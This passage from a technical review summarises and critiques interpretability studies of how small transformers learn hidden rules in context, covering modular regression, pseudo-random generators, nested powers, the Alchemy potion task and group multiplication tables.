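The counts above support this for the four-layer network. After training on 512 tasks, it answers almost every query correctly with about ten examples, whereas ratio matching would determine the answer to only about 29% of random queries with that many.

It is less certain whether the network changes algorithm. Modular regression with a single example is the same as ratio matching, since there is nothing to combine. A network could use one procedure throughout and carry it out more reliably when it has more examples to choose from, and its grids would look much the same. Cases with two to four examples, where a perfect solver would already have everything it needs, could distinguish this from a change of algorithm.

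The comparison between depths is also uneven, because the four-layer network in these grids trained on 80% of the inputs with 1,536 sequences per batch, while the two-layer network trained on 60% with the usual 1,024. Some of the difference might come from the training data. He and colleagues write that both networks learned the first two skills perfectly, but the grids show some wrong answers on multiples of earlier examples.

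In a separate test that bears on how examples combine, He and colleagues replaced some of the answers in the prompt with wrong ones. In long sequences, a single wrong answer in any position made no difference to the four-layer network's performance, and the network still performed well with about 40% of the answers wrong. The two-layer network was much less robust to wrong answers.

This result rules out a method that picks two examples and trusts them. If 40% of the answers are wrong, both answers in a random pair are right only 36% of the time. But if many pairs each contribute a vote, the right answer gets at least 36% of the votes, while the wrong votes spread over 28 other numbers at around 2% each. The right answer then wins easily. He and colleagues similarly suggest that the network uses a weighted average over examples. (The average would have to be over support for each candidate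 answer, because averaging the answers themselves as numbers makes no sense modulo 29.)

The network also tolerates false answers better here than the ideal predictor for noise-free data, which would permanently rule out the true pair after one false answer.

### Turning multiplication into rotation

Ratio matching depends on multiplication, but the circle described so far is for addition. Discrete logarithms are a standard way to turn multiplication into addition. The powers of 27 modulo 29 (27, 4, 21, 16, 26, 6 and so on) run through every number from 1 to 28 before they repeat. Each nonzero number modulo 29 is therefore 27 raised to some power, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm to the base 27.

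Multiplying two numbers modulo 29 is equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 28. For example, the logarithm of 2 is 15, and that of 3 is 19. Their sum is 34, which wraps around to 6, the logarithm of 2·3 = 6. (The number and its logarithm are equal here by coincidence.)

Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task for a network as adding modulo p − 1, because the numbers are presented as arbitrary symbols. In their experiments, subtraction and division needed about the same amount of training data. A network should therefore be able to multiply modulo 29 using a circle with 28 positions, where the numbers 1 to 28 are arranged by their discrete logarithms.

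Using logarithms also makes ratio matching easy. The input (2, 3) has the logarithms (15, 19), and its double, (4, 6), has the logarithms (2, 6). Doubling moves both logarithms forward 15 places on a 28-hour clock, so the gap between them is still 4. Every nonzero multiple of (2, 3) has this gap. A network can therefore find a matching example by looking for the same gap, then move the logarithm of that example's answer forward by the same number of places as the inputs. The answer for (2, 3) is 1, whose logarithm is 28, or 0 on the clock. Moving it forward 15 places gives the logarithm of 2, which is the right answer for (4, 6).

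### The circle of circles

He et al. found this layout in a two-layer network trained on 512 tasks. They kept the earlier examples in a prompt fixed, ran all 841 inputs through the network as the last example, and recorded the output of one first-layer attention head at the positions of x and y. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these outputs to two dimensions.

Labelling each point with the logarithms of x and y showed that the points form small circles of 28 positions, and that these small circles form a large circle of 28 positions. x determines which small circle a point belongs to. Inputs containing 0 are a special case because 0 has no logarithm, and 0 sits at the centre.

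This head attends only to the current token and the two before it, which is about the span of one example. Its circles look the same across tasks and positions in the prompt. Both facts suggest that it encodes the numbers without using the rule.

A second-layer head attends to earlier examples as well as the current one. Its outputs also form circles, but their arrangement depends on the task and on the position in the prompt. He et al. infer that this head uses the earlier examples to rescale inputs, and consider it responsible for multiplication.

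They looked for the same skill in the activations more generally by measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities group inputs by the ratio y/x, as expected if the network compares ratios to find matching examples. The activations inside the MLPs also vary in a regular pattern across the grid of inputs.

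The four-layer network is harder to interpret than the two-layer networks. In two-layer networks, the embedding table has a clear structure. Numbers with even logarithms lie on one circle, those with odd logarithms lie on another, and 0 lies between them. He et al. do not know why the network separates odd from even. They found no such structure in the four-layer network's embedding. One of its heads still produces a circle of circles, but this one goes round twice before it closes. They think this head does what the embedding and a first-layer head do together in the smaller network. Two other heads together seem to do the job of the second-layer head.

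These layouts are possible because each symbol, such as 7, means the same thing in every sequence. In the group multiplication tasks of a later section, symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next, so a network cannot use a fixed circle in this way.

### What the internal evidence leaves open

Almost all of this internal evidence is correlational. He and colleagues do not report switching off the heads with circles or copying their outputs from one run to another. They say they have reasons to believe the other heads are not essential, and leave that question for later work. Zeroing each head in turn and repeating the 841-input test would be a fairly simple check.

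The two-dimensional plots also show only part of the activity. The two components plotted account for about 40% of the variation in the first-layer head's output and about 20% in the second-layer head's. Four components account for about 60% and 40%, respectively. The rest might be noise or part of the computation.

A comparison between networks strengthens the case somewhat. In networks that trained on fewer tasks and could not solve unseen ones, the corresponding attention patterns were patchy and the circles were distorted, so the structure is correlated with the ability to solve unseen tasks. However, the networks also differ in what they trained on and in everything else they learned, so the circles could be a by-product of training on many tasks.

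The least understood step is addition, the skill that separates modular regression from ratio matching. He and colleagues suspect that the MLPs perform it, but they looked there for the kind of signals that Nanda and colleagues had found and report no clear ones. They therefore infer addition mainly from the four-layer network's correct answers, which seem to require it.

The logarithmic circle doesn't work for addition, because adding 1 has no fixed effect on the logarithm. Going from 6 to 7 moves the logarithm from 6 to 12, from 7 to 8 moves it from 12 to 17, and from 8 to 9 moves it from 17 back to 10. A network that multiplies on a circle of 28 positions presumably has to convert its results to another form before it adds them, perhaps to an ordinary circle of 29. Nobody has located this conversion or shown how a network finds the constants c₁ and c₂. He and colleagues also leave out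 the layer normalisation steps, which rescale the activations between the other parts of the network.

Exoo and colleagues give a more complete demonstration for their variable-assignment network, which adds modulo 59. Linear probes could predict the network's answer from the activations after its MLP but not from those before it, which places the addition in the MLP. The inputs to the neurons matched the expected cosines almost perfectly. Exoo and colleagues then isolated this part of the network, fed it the two numbers directly and got the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. Their task is much easier, because the two numbers to be added are written in the prompt. In the in-context task, the numbers are c₁z₁ and c₂z₂, which appear nowhere in the sequence and change with the choice of examples. An experimenter would have to find out which examples the network combines before isolating its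 adder in this way.

### Does the network ever work out a and b?

He et al. propose an algorithm, modular regression, that uses c₁ and c₂, which describe how the query relates to the example inputs. The algorithm never computes a or b. It therefore doesn't fit a literal reading of their statement that in networks that solve new tasks, "the task vector is determined at inference time", where "task vector" means (a, b). On that reading, the network would first find a and b from the examples and then apply them to the query.

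The two methods are algebraically the same. Let D = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, which is nonzero when the two examples have different ratios. The coefficients are then

a = (z₁y₂ − z₂y₁)/D and b = (x₁z₂ − x₂z₁)/D,

with division modulo p. Putting these into ax + by and collecting the terms in z₁ and z₂ gives exactly the answer from modular regression. A network that carried out either method perfectly would give the same outputs. Anyone could also learn the coefficients from a perfect network by asking it for the answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1), since these are a and b themselves. That would not show that the network had worked them out before it was asked.

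Mistakes are more informative. Two examples with different ratios determine a and b, so a network that found the coefficients first should go from answering 29 inputs correctly to answering all 841 as soon as it has two such examples. Instead, the grids fill up gradually, starting with inputs that are multiples of an earlier example. This suggests that the network relates each query to the examples rather than identifying the rule and then applying it, at least for the two-layer network and for short prompts. It does not settle how the four-layer network works after ten or more examples, when nearly all its answers are right.

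One can think of the network as a set of heuristics that apply to any task of this kind. One heuristic rescales an earlier answer, another combines two rescaled answers, and others might weigh the results. Each works for any a and b, and together they cover more inputs as the prompt grows. On this view, the network doesn't infer the hidden variable in a separate stage, and it can handle a new task because none of its heuristics depend on the tasks it was trained on. Its tolerance for false answers also fits this view, since many partly independent estimates can outweigh a few bad ones.

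This interpretation goes beyond what He and colleagues claim, and they might not accept it. Their second-layer head does depend on the task, so some information about a and b reaches it. But any mixture of earlier answers would also depend on the task, because the answers do. One could settle this by checking whether the activations just before the query arrives are the same for different sets of examples from one task. A later section on hidden variables describes tests of this kind.

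The result may also depend heavily on the choice of equation. If a rule's answers cannot be built from earlier answers, a network might have to work out the hidden variable first.

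## Hidden rules with several parts: number generators, nested powers and potion chemistry

The networks trained on z = ax + by mod 29 may never have isolated the two coefficients. Researchers have since tried hidden variables with more parts, or with parts that have to work together: the settings of a random number generator, the bases of two nested powers, and the "chemistry" that decides how potions change a set of stones.

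### A generator modulo 8

A linear congruential generator is a simple program whose output looks random. It starts from a number called the seed and repeatedly applies the rule x′ = (ax + c) mod m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 8 and a seed of 1, the next number is (5·1 + 3) mod 8 = 0. The sequence runs 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. The hidden variable consists of the multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m. In the easier setting, all sequences share one modulus, and the test sequences have unseen values of a and c. In the harder setting, the test moduli are also missing from training.

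Every test sequence runs through all m numbers before it repeats. A generator does this only if c and m have no common factor and a − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of m, and by 4 if m is. The example modulo 8 meets these conditions. A prime modulus such as 29 would allow only a = 1, and the sequence would then add c each time. The tests therefore use composite moduli, whose sequences have a regularity that is visible when the numbers are written in binary.

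| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| First binary digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle binary digit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last binary digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last digit repeats every 2 steps, the middle digit every 4 and the first digit every 8. For larger powers of 2, too, the k-th digit from the end repeats every 2^k steps. A network can therefore predict the last two digits of the next number by copying them from the number four steps before it, without knowing a or c.

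### Copying digits from earlier in the sequence

For a fixed modulus of 2048 (2¹¹), a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough. A single layer can't contain an induction head, but here the useful position is always the same distance back, so the attention head can find it by position alone.

Tao and colleagues gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the binary digits. Principal component analysis of its embedding table shows that it learned them. The first component separates odd from even numbers, and the next two sort numbers by their remainder after division by 4. For m = 7776, which is 2⁵·3⁵, the networks used remainders modulo powers of 2 and of 3, a representation called a residue number system.

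Accuracy rises in steps as the prompt grows, with a jump at each position that is a power of 2. At each jump, the network can attend twice as far back and copy one more digit. Its attention head attends most to the position 2^k steps back, where 2^k is the largest power of 2 that fits into the prompt so far. It attends second most to the position half as far back, and a little to several others.

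The researchers tested this account by masking positions. With only the most attended position left, the network still copied the lowest k digits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Restoring the second most attended position improved the copying but barely helped with the higher digits, so those must depend on the weaker attention to other positions. The MLP then combines the information. Each of its neurons has an activation that varies periodically with the number about to be predicted, and these patterns add up at the right answer, much as the cosines do in networks that add modulo 113.

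An ideal solver who knew the modulus m, whatever its size, would need only three numbers from the sequence. The difference between neighbouring numbers is multiplied by a at each step, so the opening 1, 0, 3 gives differences of −1 and 3. Hence a = −3, or 5 modulo 8, and c = 3 follows from the first step. Tao and colleagues trained two-layer networks on moduli from 2¹⁶ to 2³², and these needed far more numbers. The count required for perfect accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so it was about 16 times larger at the top of that range than at the bottom.

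This slow growth is hard to explain if the network solves for a and c, but it fits a network that exploits repeating digits. The multipliers and increments tested in these runs had never occurred in training, even in other pairs. This is a stricter test than the new combinations modulo 29, but a network that copies digits would probably still pass it.

The scaling result has weaknesses. To keep the vocabulary small, the researchers split each number into digits in base 256, which gives the network part of the digit structure it would otherwise have to learn. They also plotted the best of five runs, and at 2³² only one run in five reached and kept perfect accuracy.

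### Estimating a modulus the network has never seen

Transformers need at least three layers to handle unseen moduli, and accuracy drops sharply with fewer. Tao and colleagues leave open whether shallower networks can't express a solution or just fail to find it in training. Unseen moduli are harder because the suitable digits depend on the modulus. Binary works for 2048, but 2352 is 2⁴·3·7² and needs remainders modulo powers of 2, 3 and 7.

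In the four-layer network that the researchers examined, different first-layer heads group numbers by their remainder modulo 4, 3 or 14, which prepares several kinds of digit at once. To test whether the network uses these groupings, the researchers replaced one head's output with its average value. Without the modulo 14 head, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits of sequences modulo 2352, though it stayed above chance on the other digits. Removing the modulo 3 head slightly improved some predictions modulo 2048, where remainders after division by 3 are useless.

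To choose among these digits, the network needs an estimate of the modulus, m. Another first-layer head attends only to the largest numbers so far. Every number in the sequence is smaller than m, so the largest one gives a lower limit on m that tightens as the prompt grows. In a sequence with modulus 2048, the head's output was most similar to the embedding of 2033. When the researchers replaced this output with the same head's output from a sequence with modulus 1024 and the same a, c and seed, the network often predicted numbers below 1024, as if the modulus had changed. Replacing the outputs of other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never had this effect.

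This is good causal evidence that the network internally estimates one part of the hidden variable. It is less certain how the network gets from 2033 to 2048. Tao and colleagues suggest that it has already copied the lowest five binary digits and so is working in units of 32. Dividing 2033 by 32 gives about 63.5, which rounds to 64, and 64·32 is 2048. They call this argument hypothetical, and they could not work out in detail how the network computes the higher digits.

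Arithmetic gives an exact way to find m, which the network does not appear to use. The sequence 1, 0, 3, 2 has the differences −1, 3 and −1. The first times the third, minus the square of the second, is 1 − 9 = −8, and this quantity is always a multiple of m. The greatest common divisor of a few such multiples is usually m. To reach even 60% accuracy, the networks instead needed more elements as m grew, roughly as m to a power between 0.24 and 0.33. The tokens mattered here too. Networks did better on powers of 2 when the numbers were in base 256 (2⁸), and on powers of 3 when they were in base 243 (3⁵).

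Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, made the task harder by hiding the generator's state. In a permuted congruential generator, the state s still updates to a·s + c mod m, but the output is a scrambled and shortened version of s. Networks could predict these sequences for unseen a and c after about ½√m elements, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². When they kept only the top binary digit of an unscrambled state, with m = 2¹⁶, a network still predicted it with 95% accuracy by the 256th element. Accuracy still jumps at powers of 2, so some of the repeating structure evidently survives the scrambling, but nobody has traced the full mechanism.

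### Powers inside powers

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* nests one rule inside another, using the function b^(a^x) mod P, whereas a number generator applies the same rule at every step. The hidden variable is the pair of bases (a, b). In the main experiments P is 59, and each base is one of the 28 numbers whose powers produce every number from 1 to 58 modulo P. Training includes every base but leaves out a fifth of the 784 possible pairs.

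A smaller case, with P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, shows what combining the two parts involves. The inner power is 3² = 9, and 5⁹ leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Powers of 5 modulo 7 repeat every six steps, so only the exponent's remainder modulo 6 matters. Here that remainder is 3, and 5³ = 125 also leaves 6. But an example of the inner task on its own would give 3² mod 7, which is 2, and using 2 as the exponent gives 5² = 25, which leaves 4 instead of 6. A network therefore has to identify a from the examples and then compute a^x modulo P − 1, which doesn't appear in any example, rather than feed the answer to one subtask into the other.

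The researchers compared two groups of eight-layer networks, each with 24 examples per prompt. In the first group, prompts started with examples of a^x mod P, continued with b^x mod P and ended with the full task, split, for example, into 10, 10 and 4 examples or 4, 4 and 16. In the second group, prompts had 24 examples of the full task. The second group was also trained on the single powers in separate sequences, so that both groups received the same kinds of example with the same weight in training.

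Both groups reached high accuracy on unseen pairs of bases. The subtask-first networks made fewer errors at the same positions in the prompt, and they often answered the first full-task query correctly, before they had seen any example of the full task. The other group's errors fell gradually and then levelled off, with some mistakes even near the end. The advantage also appeared modulo 37 for every split tested. Modulo 41, it appeared only with 11 examples of each single power, because with fewer the networks did not master the single powers.

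However, prompts of equal length don't necessarily contain equal information. Modulo 59, one example of a single power almost always determines its base, since the 28 bases give 28 different answers for 56 of the 59 possible inputs. One example of the full task can't determine the pair of bases, because there are 784 pairs and only 58 possible answers. The subtask-first prompts therefore make the hidden variable much easier to identify. Each group was also trained and tested on its own format, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training on subtask-first prompts from the benefit of reading one at test time.

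Linear probes suggest that the two groups compute the answer differently. In networks trained on the 10-10-4 split, a probe could read both b and a^x mod 58 while the network worked on the full task. The probe worked best in layers 5 and 6 of 8, before the final answer was ready. In the full-task-only networks, the same values were much harder to read. With 12 or 16 full-task examples at the end of the prompt, the values were easy to read at the first full-task query but harder to read at later ones. The network may have used the subtasks until it had seen enough full-task examples.

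A test with misleading prompts supports this. The researchers showed subtask examples for one pair of bases, then full-task examples for another. Networks trained on the 10-10-4 and 8-8-8 splits failed completely and did not improve as they saw more of the correct full-task examples. Networks trained on the 4-4-16 split improved slightly, starting after a single example. So a network can rely on subtask examples, full-task examples, or some of each, depending on the prompts it trained on. The researchers regard their evidence about the mechanism as correlational, and they did not patch a different value of a^x into the middle layers to see whether the answer changes to match.

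### Potions, stones and a hidden cube

The Alchemy benchmark began as a reinforcement learning game in which potions change the features of stones. Each stone has a colour, a size, a roundness and a reward. The hidden variable is the chemistry, which specifies eight stones at the corners of a cube and the effects of six potions. The potions form three opposite pairs, such as red and green, and each pair moves a stone back and forth along one direction of the cube. One potion can change several features at once.

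The rewards follow the same pattern in every chemistry. One corner has a reward of +15, its three neighbours have +1, the next three corners have −1, and the corner opposite the first has −3.

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) turns the game into a prediction task with 1,571 chemistries, a tenth of them withheld for testing. A four-layer transformer reads examples from one chemistry and predicts which of 108 possible stones results from a new query. The task has three variants.

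| Variant | Examples in the prompt | Query | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | 16 single steps, with one pair of potions left out | One of the missing potions | 181 |
| Composition | All 24 single steps | 2 to 5 potions in a row | 270 to 273 |
| Decomposition | 48 to 240 sequences, all of the same length (2 to 5 potions) | One potion | 581 to 3,605 |

Leaving out a pair of potions splits the cube into two squares of four stones, and the answer is always in the square without the query stone. Only one potion of each remaining pair has an effect on any given stone, so if red and yellow work on the query stone, the answer is the one stone in that square on which both also work.

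Saha and colleagues split the network's accuracy into three factors to see when it learned each part:

P(right stone) = P(one of the eight) × P(right square | one of the eight) × P(right stone | right square).

The network learned to stay within the eight stones of the chemistry by about epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The third factor, for the exact stone, rose next, between about epochs 100 and 240. The network learned to choose the right square only between about epochs 220 and 320, though it would seem natural to learn this before the exact stone. Before that, its accuracy on the square dipped below the 50% expected from guessing.

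The rewards explain this odd order. A stone with a reward of +15 has only +1 stones as neighbours, so the network can pick out likely neighbours from the rewards without learning what the potions do. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own square and one is in the opposite square. A network that picks a neighbour at random therefore chooses the right square only a third of the time, but whenever it does, it also chooses the right stone. The network also learned faster on queries with +15 and −3 stones, whose neighbours can be identified exactly from the rewards.

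### Taking the rewards away

To test this explanation, Saha and colleagues removed reward information from the prompt at many points in training, without retraining the network. They replaced the reward with an "unknown" token, set the reward's embedding to zero, or blocked attention to it.

Removing every reward from the prompt cut accuracy to below 10%. The researchers conclude that the network needs the rewards, but part of this drop was unavoidable because the correct answer includes the stone's reward, which the prompt no longer includes.

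When only the query stone's reward was removed, accuracy still rose above 40%, though it never became perfect, and the last two stages reversed order. The network was now better at choosing the right square than at choosing the right stone within it, so it could still use the division of the cube into two squares when it couldn't use the rewards to find neighbours.

The researchers removed the reward only at test time, so the reversal shows what the trained weights could still do without it. A network that never saw rewards might learn in a different order. Training one from scratch on stones without rewards would show whether it does, and whether the potions alone are enough for it to learn the task.

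### Composing is easier than decomposing, at least on a cube

In the composition variant, the networks first learned to answer with one of the eight stones, then to choose a stone that the given number of potions could reach, and finally to pick the right one. Queries with five potions took no longer to learn than queries with two.

The cube may make this easier than it sounds. Opposite potions cancel, and moves in different directions don't interfere, so any sequence amounts to at most three moves. A network can compute the final position in each direction separately, without following the stone from corner to corner. Saha and colleagues suspect that the shape of the graph explains why their result differs from those of other studies, in which longer chains are usually harder.

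The networks learned decomposition more slowly as the example sequences grew from two potions to five. They quickly learned to answer with one of the eight stones, but then stayed at 12.5% accuracy, which is chance among eight, for many epochs. Next they learned which four stones the query potion can lead to, and soon after that they learned the exact stone.

The decomposition and composition prompts differ too much to show whether transformers find taking rules apart harder than putting them together. The five-potion decomposition prompts are more than six times as long as the two-potion ones, while the composition prompts hardly change in length. The examples also reveal different things. Two potions in a row never take a stone to a neighbouring corner, whereas the sequence red, yellow, green has the same result as yellow alone and so reveals a single step. Any claim about decomposition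 itself would first need an experiment with prompts of equal length.

### Do later stages depend on earlier ones?

All three tasks produce plateaus and sudden gains during training, but in the number-generator task the later ability does not depend on the earlier one. Tao and colleagues' networks first learned the training sequences that repeat within the prompt, because these are easy to continue by copying. They learned the longer-period sequences only later, at the same time as they began to succeed on unseen moduli. But networks trained only on the long-period sequences also generalised, and without the delay. Networks trained only on the short-period sequences never generalised.

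Earlier learning can still help. Tao and Barkeshli's networks made almost no progress on scrambled generators with m = 2²⁰ in 75,000 training steps, reaching only 4% accuracy at the 640th element. Starting from the weights of a network trained on m = 2¹⁸ removed the long plateau, and mixing in a little data from smaller moduli also helped. The comparison stopped at a fixed number of steps, so longer training might have made these techniques unnecessary.

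For nested powers, the order of learning depended on the prompts, even when the function and bases were the same. Networks trained on the 4-4-16 split learned the full task from its own examples before they mastered the single powers. With the 10-10-4 split, they mastered the single powers first and only then improved on the full task. This is a reason for caution about the order in which networks learn algebraic skills in the group multiplication tasks of the next section.

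In Alchemy, part of the learning order follows from the definitions. The right stone is always one of the eight, so a network can't learn to name it without also learning to stay within the eight. Only the order of the later factors is an empirical finding, and it varied between runs. Some networks that failed on five-potion decomposition learned the last two stages in reverse. Across different training settings and seeds, only about 7% of runs on the missing-steps variant finished the task, and the detailed curves come from those runs.

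Saha and colleagues also froze single layers partway through training while the rest of the network kept learning. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage delayed the later stages, sometimes beyond the end of training, while freezing the embedding table usually mattered less. The transformer layers evidently still had something to learn after the first stage. The experiment does not establish that this later learning built on what they learned in the first stage, because freezing a layer also prevents it from learning anything unrelated to that stage.

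## Group multiplication with symbols that change meaning

The potions in the Alchemy task change their effects from one chemistry to the next, but the networks relied on the rewards, which always follow the same pattern. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which no symbol has a fixed meaning. The network reads products such as bk = c, where each letter stands for an element of a hidden group, and in the next sequence the same letters stand for other elements.

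### Groups and their tables

A finite group is a finite set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, so (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. A multiplication table with one entry for each ordered pair of elements records the whole rule (*Grokking as a Subspace Search*, 2026).

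Todd and colleagues used two families of groups. The cyclic group Cₙ works like addition modulo n. The dihedral group Dₙ consists of the n rotations and n reflections that map a regular n-sided polygon onto itself. The order of multiplication never matters in a cyclic group, but it can in Dₙ when n is at least 3, because rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first.

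This is the multiplication table of D₃, the symmetries of a triangle, under one possible assignment of letters. The letter g is the identity, b and n are the other two rotations, and k, c and p are the reflections. The row gives the left-hand element of each product.

| | g | b | n | k | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | g | b | n | k | c | p |
| b | b | n | g | c | p | k |
| n | n | g | b | p | k | c |
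| k | k | p | c | g | n | b |
| c | c | k | p | b | g | n |
| p | p | c | k | n | b | g |

Every letter appears exactly once in each row and each column. This follows from the cancellation law, which holds in every group. If y and z are different, then xy and xz are different, and so are yx and zx.

### A new assignment for every sequence

The training set contains eleven groups, C₃ to C₁₀ and D₃ to D₅. For each sequence, the experimenters draw one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total. They randomly assign each element a different letter from a vocabulary of 16, then write out 200 random products, which they call facts. Each fact takes five tokens, including the equals sign and the comma, so a sequence is about 1,000 tokens long. The main network has 4 layers with 8 attention heads each and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream.

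The hidden variable is the choice of groups together with the assignment of letters. A single copy of C₈ can receive its letters in about 519 million ways, which produce about 130 million different tables. The networks usually converged within 75,000 steps of 128 sequences, or fewer than 10 million sequences in total. At least nine out of ten C₈ tables in a test are therefore unseen tasks, even though C₈ itself was in training. (C₃ has only 1,680 possible tables, so a network could conceivably store those.)

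Reassigning the letters also prevents the network from storing arithmetic in its embedding table. The letter g can be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in another, so no fixed position on a circle would work for it.

### Accuracy on groups and on looser structures

Accuracy rose with the number of facts in the prompt, and larger groups needed more facts. But random sequences often repeat facts, so the network can answer about 45% of queries after 50 facts, and about 90% after 200, by copying from earlier in the prompt. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested held-out queries, where the prompt contains neither the fact in question nor the same fact with its two letters swapped. The network's accuracy on these still became almost perfect, rising abruptly during training.

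There are five groups with eight elements. Two of them, C₈ and D₄, were in training, and the network did about as well on the other three. The researchers then tried structures that lack some of the properties of a group:

- A semigroup is associative but need not have an identity or inverses. With enough facts, the network was nearly perfect on held-out queries.
- A quasigroup has each letter once in every row and column but need not be associative. Accuracy on held-out queries never exceeded 50%.
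- A magma can have any table at all. Accuracy on held-out queries was close to zero.

The rest of a randomly filled table gives no information about the missing entry, so the magma result is less serious than it looks. With eight elements, however, guessing would still be right one time in eight, so a score near zero suggests that the network applies the cancellation law where it doesn't hold. The right answer in such a table also appears elsewhere in the same row or column about 85% of the time, so a network that excludes the letters already there would usually exclude the right answer.

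The cancellation law holds in quasigroups. When cancellation left only one possible answer, the network reached 100% accuracy with about 50 facts. The low overall score is harder to explain, because cancellation determines the answer to about 85% of held-out queries if all 200 facts come from one ten-element quasigroup. The network seems to use the rule less reliably in long prompts, a weakness that also appears in its results on groups.

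The semigroup result is also puzzling, because associativity is the only property that all semigroups share and the network handles it worst. The semigroups in the test may have had other regularities that the network could use.

### Five ways to fill in a missing product

Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies. The examples below all use the D₃ table above.

| Strategy | Facts in the prompt | Query | Answer |
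|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | bk=c, pc=b | bk | c |
| Commutative copying | bn=g, pc=b | nb | g |
| Identity recognition | gp=p, bk=c | gk | k |
| Closure-based cancellation | nb=g, nn=b, nc=k, bk=c, pk=n | nk | p |
| Associative composition | nn=b, pn=k, kn=c | pb | c |

Verbatim copying repeats the answer to an identical earlier query. Commutative copying takes the answer from a fact with the two letters swapped, which works for bn and nb but not for every pair in this group. Identity recognition uses the fact gp = p. Only the identity leaves another element unchanged, so g must be the identity and gk = k.

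Closure-based cancellation resembles solving a sudoku, because no letter can repeat within a row or column of a group's multiplication table. The product nk must be one of g, b, n, k, c and p, the six letters in the facts that involve n or k, because a group is closed under multiplication. The products nb, nn and nc are in the same row as nk, which rules out their values, g, b and k. The products bk and pk are in the same column, which rules out c and n, so nk must be p.

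Associative composition replaces a letter with a product. The first fact is that b = nn, so pb = p(nn) = (pn)n = kn = c. In principle, this works without knowing which group the letters come from, since associativity holds in every group.

### Testing one strategy at a time

In an ordinary sequence, several strategies often give the same answer. If a prompt contains gk = k and gp = p, for example, the network can answer the query gk by copying or by recognising the identity. To tell the strategies apart, Todd and colleagues built a separate test set for each one. Each sequence contains the facts that the strategy needs, and they removed duplicate facts and facts with the two symbols swapped wherever copying would have given the answer.

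They also wrote a program for each strategy and counted how many ordinary queries it could solve. They applied the programs in the order of the table, each one only to the queries the earlier ones had not solved. The first two numeric columns below give the results, averaged over prompt lengths, and the last two give the network's accuracy on the targeted test sets.

| Strategy | Share of training sequences it can solve | Share of held-out queries it can solve | Network's accuracy, 50 facts | Network's accuracy, 200 facts |
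|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | excluded | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | excluded | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Closure-based cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% | 76% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% | 40% |
| All five together | 90.4% | 84.7% | | |
| Network on the same sequences | 92.4% | 87.3% | | |

The totals come within three points of the network's accuracy, so the five strategies could account for nearly everything it gets right. But the shares depend on the order of the programs, because a query that copying solves never counts towards the identity rule, even if that rule would solve it too. The published sample code also counts a query as solvable by commutative copying whenever the swapped fact is in the prompt, without checking that the copied answer is correct. In dihedral groups that answer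 is often wrong, so the 12.1% is probably a little too high.

More seriously, a strategy can cover a query that the network gets wrong. The network solves only about 60% of the associative problems. If that rate applied to the 16.9% of held-out queries assigned to associativity, the strategies would account for about 78% of held-out queries, leaving roughly nine percentage points of the network's accuracy unexplained instead of 2.6.

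The network may not use associativity at all. Cancellation can often narrow the answer to two or three letters, and guessing among those would do much better than guessing blindly. Todd and colleagues, however, interpret the 60% as partial learning of the rule. Scores on these problems varied widely between training configurations, from 52% for an eight-layer network to 88% for a four-layer network of double width. Both networks still scored near 99% on held-out queries, so a network can largely do without associativity, the property that defines the task most completely.

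Long prompts also reduce accuracy on cancellation, from 97% to 76%. One plausible reason is that copying solves 90% of training queries at that length, so the network gets little practice at anything else. On C₃, which has only nine possible facts, held-out accuracy starts to fall after 25 facts.

### One head that copies

The targeted tests show what the network can do with certain facts, but not how. To find the parts responsible for copying, Todd and colleagues patched attention head outputs at the final equals sign, one head at a time, from a prompt that contained the answer into one where copying was impossible. A head's indirect effect is the average rise this causes in the probability of the copied answer.

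One head in the last layer had an indirect effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The last-layer head attends to the answer letter in the matching earlier fact and raises that letter's probability. It has to match a pair of tokens, whereas an ordinary induction head matches a single token.

The same head performs commutative copying, with an indirect effect of 0.48. If the prompt contains both the exact fact and the swapped one, the head attends to the exact one. When the researchers inserted a second version of the fact with a wrong answer, the head attended to both versions and raised the probability of both the correct and the wrong answer.

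This indiscriminate copying causes errors in dihedral groups. With the assignment above, bk is c but kb is p. After reading bk = c, the head would raise the probability of c for the query kb. In prompts from dihedral groups that contained a swapped fact, the head's top letter matched the letter it attended to 97% of the time but was the right answer only 32.5% of the time. Most of this gap arises because many pairs of elements in these groups do not commute. Among pairs of different elements, only 40% commute in D₃, 57% in D₄ and 33% in D₅.

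The 32.5% applies only to the output of one head. The rest of the network can still correct that output, for example by ruling out c because another product in the same column already equals c.

### Recognising the identity

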